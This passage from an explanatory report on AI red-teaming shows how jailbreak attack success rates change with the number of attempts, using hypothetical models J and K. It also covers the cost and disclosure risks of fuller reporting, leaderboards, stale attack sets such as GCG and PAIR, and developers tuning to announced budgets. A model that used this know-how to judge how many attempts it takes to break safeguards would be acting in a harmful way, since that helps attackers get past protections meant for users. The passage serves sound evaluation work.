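| Requests by number of successes | 20 with 0, 60 with 5, 100 with 20, 20 with 100 | 100 with 0, 40 with 2, 30 with 50, 30 with 400 | |
| Requests never broken | 10% | 50% | |
| Broken requests: judge's count → after checking by hand | 187 → 180 | 104 → 100 | |
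| Harmful responses in 1,000 unflagged ones | 0 | 0 | |
| Distinct responses divided by attempts (median) | 0.97 | 0.93 | |
| Cost of model plus judge | $420 + $600 | $900 + $600 | |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. The intervals for the gap assume that a request's difficulty for J is unrelated to its difficulty for K. In real data, the same requests are often hard for both models, which would usually make the gap intervals narrower.

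J is safer against one attempt, and K is safer against 100 or more. The data support this reversal because the tester chose the four budgets in advance and the intervals at 1 and 100 attempts lie on opposite sides of zero. At ten attempts, the order is uncertain. The success counts place the crossing between the 15th and 16th attempts, which can't be determined from the four ASRs alone.

The counts also show why the ranking reverses. K gives harmful answers on 40% of attempts for 30 of its requests, but it never gives one for half of its requests. For most of its requests, J gives harmful answers on 0.5% to 2% of attempts, so a single attempt rarely produces one, but 1,000 attempts at the same request almost always do.

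Even this report leaves some doubt about the unbroken requests. If a check of 1,000 unflagged responses finds no harm, the judge could still have missed harm in up to 0.3% of all unflagged responses. K's 100 unbroken requests produced 100,000 responses, so up to 300 could be harmful, enough to break all 100 requests.

### Is the fuller report too expensive or too revealing?

Testing J and K took 400,000 responses, which many academic groups can't afford. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests let researchers try ideas quickly and can reveal a large effect at low cost. A tester can also use fewer attempts while keeping the limit of 1,000 per request, by making 100 attempts on every request and then continuing only on those not yet broken. Testing J would then take at most about 81,000 attempts instead of 200,000, and testing K at most about 139,000. The tester would have full success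 counts for only the first 100 attempts, but could still fairly estimate the share of requests broken within 1,000, provided someone confirms each success before dropping the request.

Some attacks require too many model responses to repeat even a hundred times on each request. According to Beyer and colleagues, one PAIR search takes up to 60 responses from the target. A hundred independent searches on each of 200 requests could therefore take 1.2 million responses from the target, and about as many from the attacking model and the judge. For such attacks, a stated maximum of ten searches per request is reasonable, as long as nobody presents the result as evidence about a thousand searches.

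Publishing working prompts would clearly help attackers, and so would publishing a list of the dangerous tasks on which a model's safeguards are weakest. The minimum report needs neither, because its success counts don't identify the requests. Nguyen and colleagues ask testers to keep all prompts and responses in their original order, but also to take care when releasing sensitive outputs. An outside evaluator could inspect the full records in confidence.

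Attackers can learn a little from the curve, since it suggests how many attempts they may need. But they can find out much of this by trying, while buyers usually can't run the tests themselves. For the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, a developer could reasonably combine the results with those for other topics and publish only the combined figures.

### What about readers who want one rank?

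A leaderboard can sort models by ASR at one attempt budget if the column heading states the budget, models with no clear difference share a rank, and a note beside each pair of models whose ASR curves cross gives the number of attempts at which they cross. In the example, a table sorted by ASR@100 would put K first, with a note that J is safer for up to 15 attempts.

Headlines can also mislead readers even when the details are available. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting safety regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline, including that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection. Digital Applied's summary of the same card highlights a fivefold improvement against coding attacks. Both could be accurate, because the results cover different tests, but a reader who saw only one would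 get the wrong overall impression. Developers should therefore put the ASR at both the smallest and largest budgets in the summary, where most people will look.

### Old attacks and known targets

A stored set of attacks loses value as developers train against it. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. Its stored jailbreaks have a different problem, because attacker models wrote them to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it therefore expects GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower. The comparison shows that Astra resists attacks that worked on its predecessors, but not how much of Astra's lead over them would remain with prompts written to defeat Astra.

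Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, which tests whether the defence works against unfamiliar attacks. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new hidden test sets regularly, perhaps every quarter. A report should give the date of its attack set and retest older models on each new set. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and test sets change.

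Announcing the budgets in advance stops testers from picking whichever N favours their model, but developers then know what to optimise for. If leaderboards used only ASR@100, a developer could do well with a model like K and ignore the 30 requests on which it fails almost at once. Something similar has happened with attack methods. Beyer and colleagues describe the model R2D2, which was trained against the attack GCG and held up fairly well against similar attacks but remained vulnerable to PAIR.

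Publishing the success counts removes much of this incentive, because anyone can use them to calculate ASR at a budget the developer didn't target. It is harder to stop developers from targeting the stated maximum, because the counts don't cover attempts beyond it. An outside tester could choose a larger maximum in advance and reveal it only after the developer has submitted the model.

### Reading a card that gives only a single-attempt rate

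A single-attempt rate still limits the range of possible values on the rest of the curve, as does an ASR measured at a larger budget. OpenAI's result for Astra implies that 0.21% of prompt injection queries succeeded. If repeated queries were independent, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.21% to 19% after 100 attempts, and from 0.21% to 88% after 1,000.

Two single-attempt rates can also show the minimum number of attempts for which a ranking will hold. If one model's rate is r times the other's, the models can't change places within the first r attempts, because N attempts can raise the lower rate by a factor of N at most. Astra's predecessor had a rate of 3.77%, about 18 times Astra's, so Astra stays ahead for at least 18 attempts of the same kind. For J and K, the ratio guarantees the order for only three attempts, although their curves don't cross until after the 15th.

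These limits assume the published rates are exact, so a rate of zero can be misleading. If a model resists one attempt on each of 200 requests, its true ASR@1 could still be 1.5%, and its ASR@100 could be as high as 78%.

The reader should also check how the tester produced the single response. At temperature 0, the published rate is the share of prompts whose most probable response is harmful. It doesn't estimate p at the temperature the deployed chatbot uses, and even the limits above don't apply.
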